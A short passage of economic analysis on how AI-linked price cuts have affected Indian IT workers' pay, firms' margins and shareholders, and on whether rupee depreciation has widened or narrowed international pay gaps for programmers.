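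Price cuts seem to have affected workers mainly through stagnant pay in routine jobs and weak demand for experienced staff, and to have barely reduced companies' profit margins. (Shareholders have still lost out, because the Nifty IT index of Indian technology shares had fallen by a fifth in 2026 by the time of the Reuters report.) AI is probably not the only cause, because clients were also cutting back for ordinary economic reasons.

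Stagnant rupee pay counts against the prediction that AI would narrow pay gaps between countries. The ten firms' sales figures imply that the rupee lost about 4% against the dollar in 2025/26, so a programmer in Pune whose salary stayed the same became about 4% cheaper for an American buyer. Unless American pay fell by as much, the gap widened for ordinary programmers. It may have narrowed for AI specialists, whose pay rose much faster than the rupee fell.
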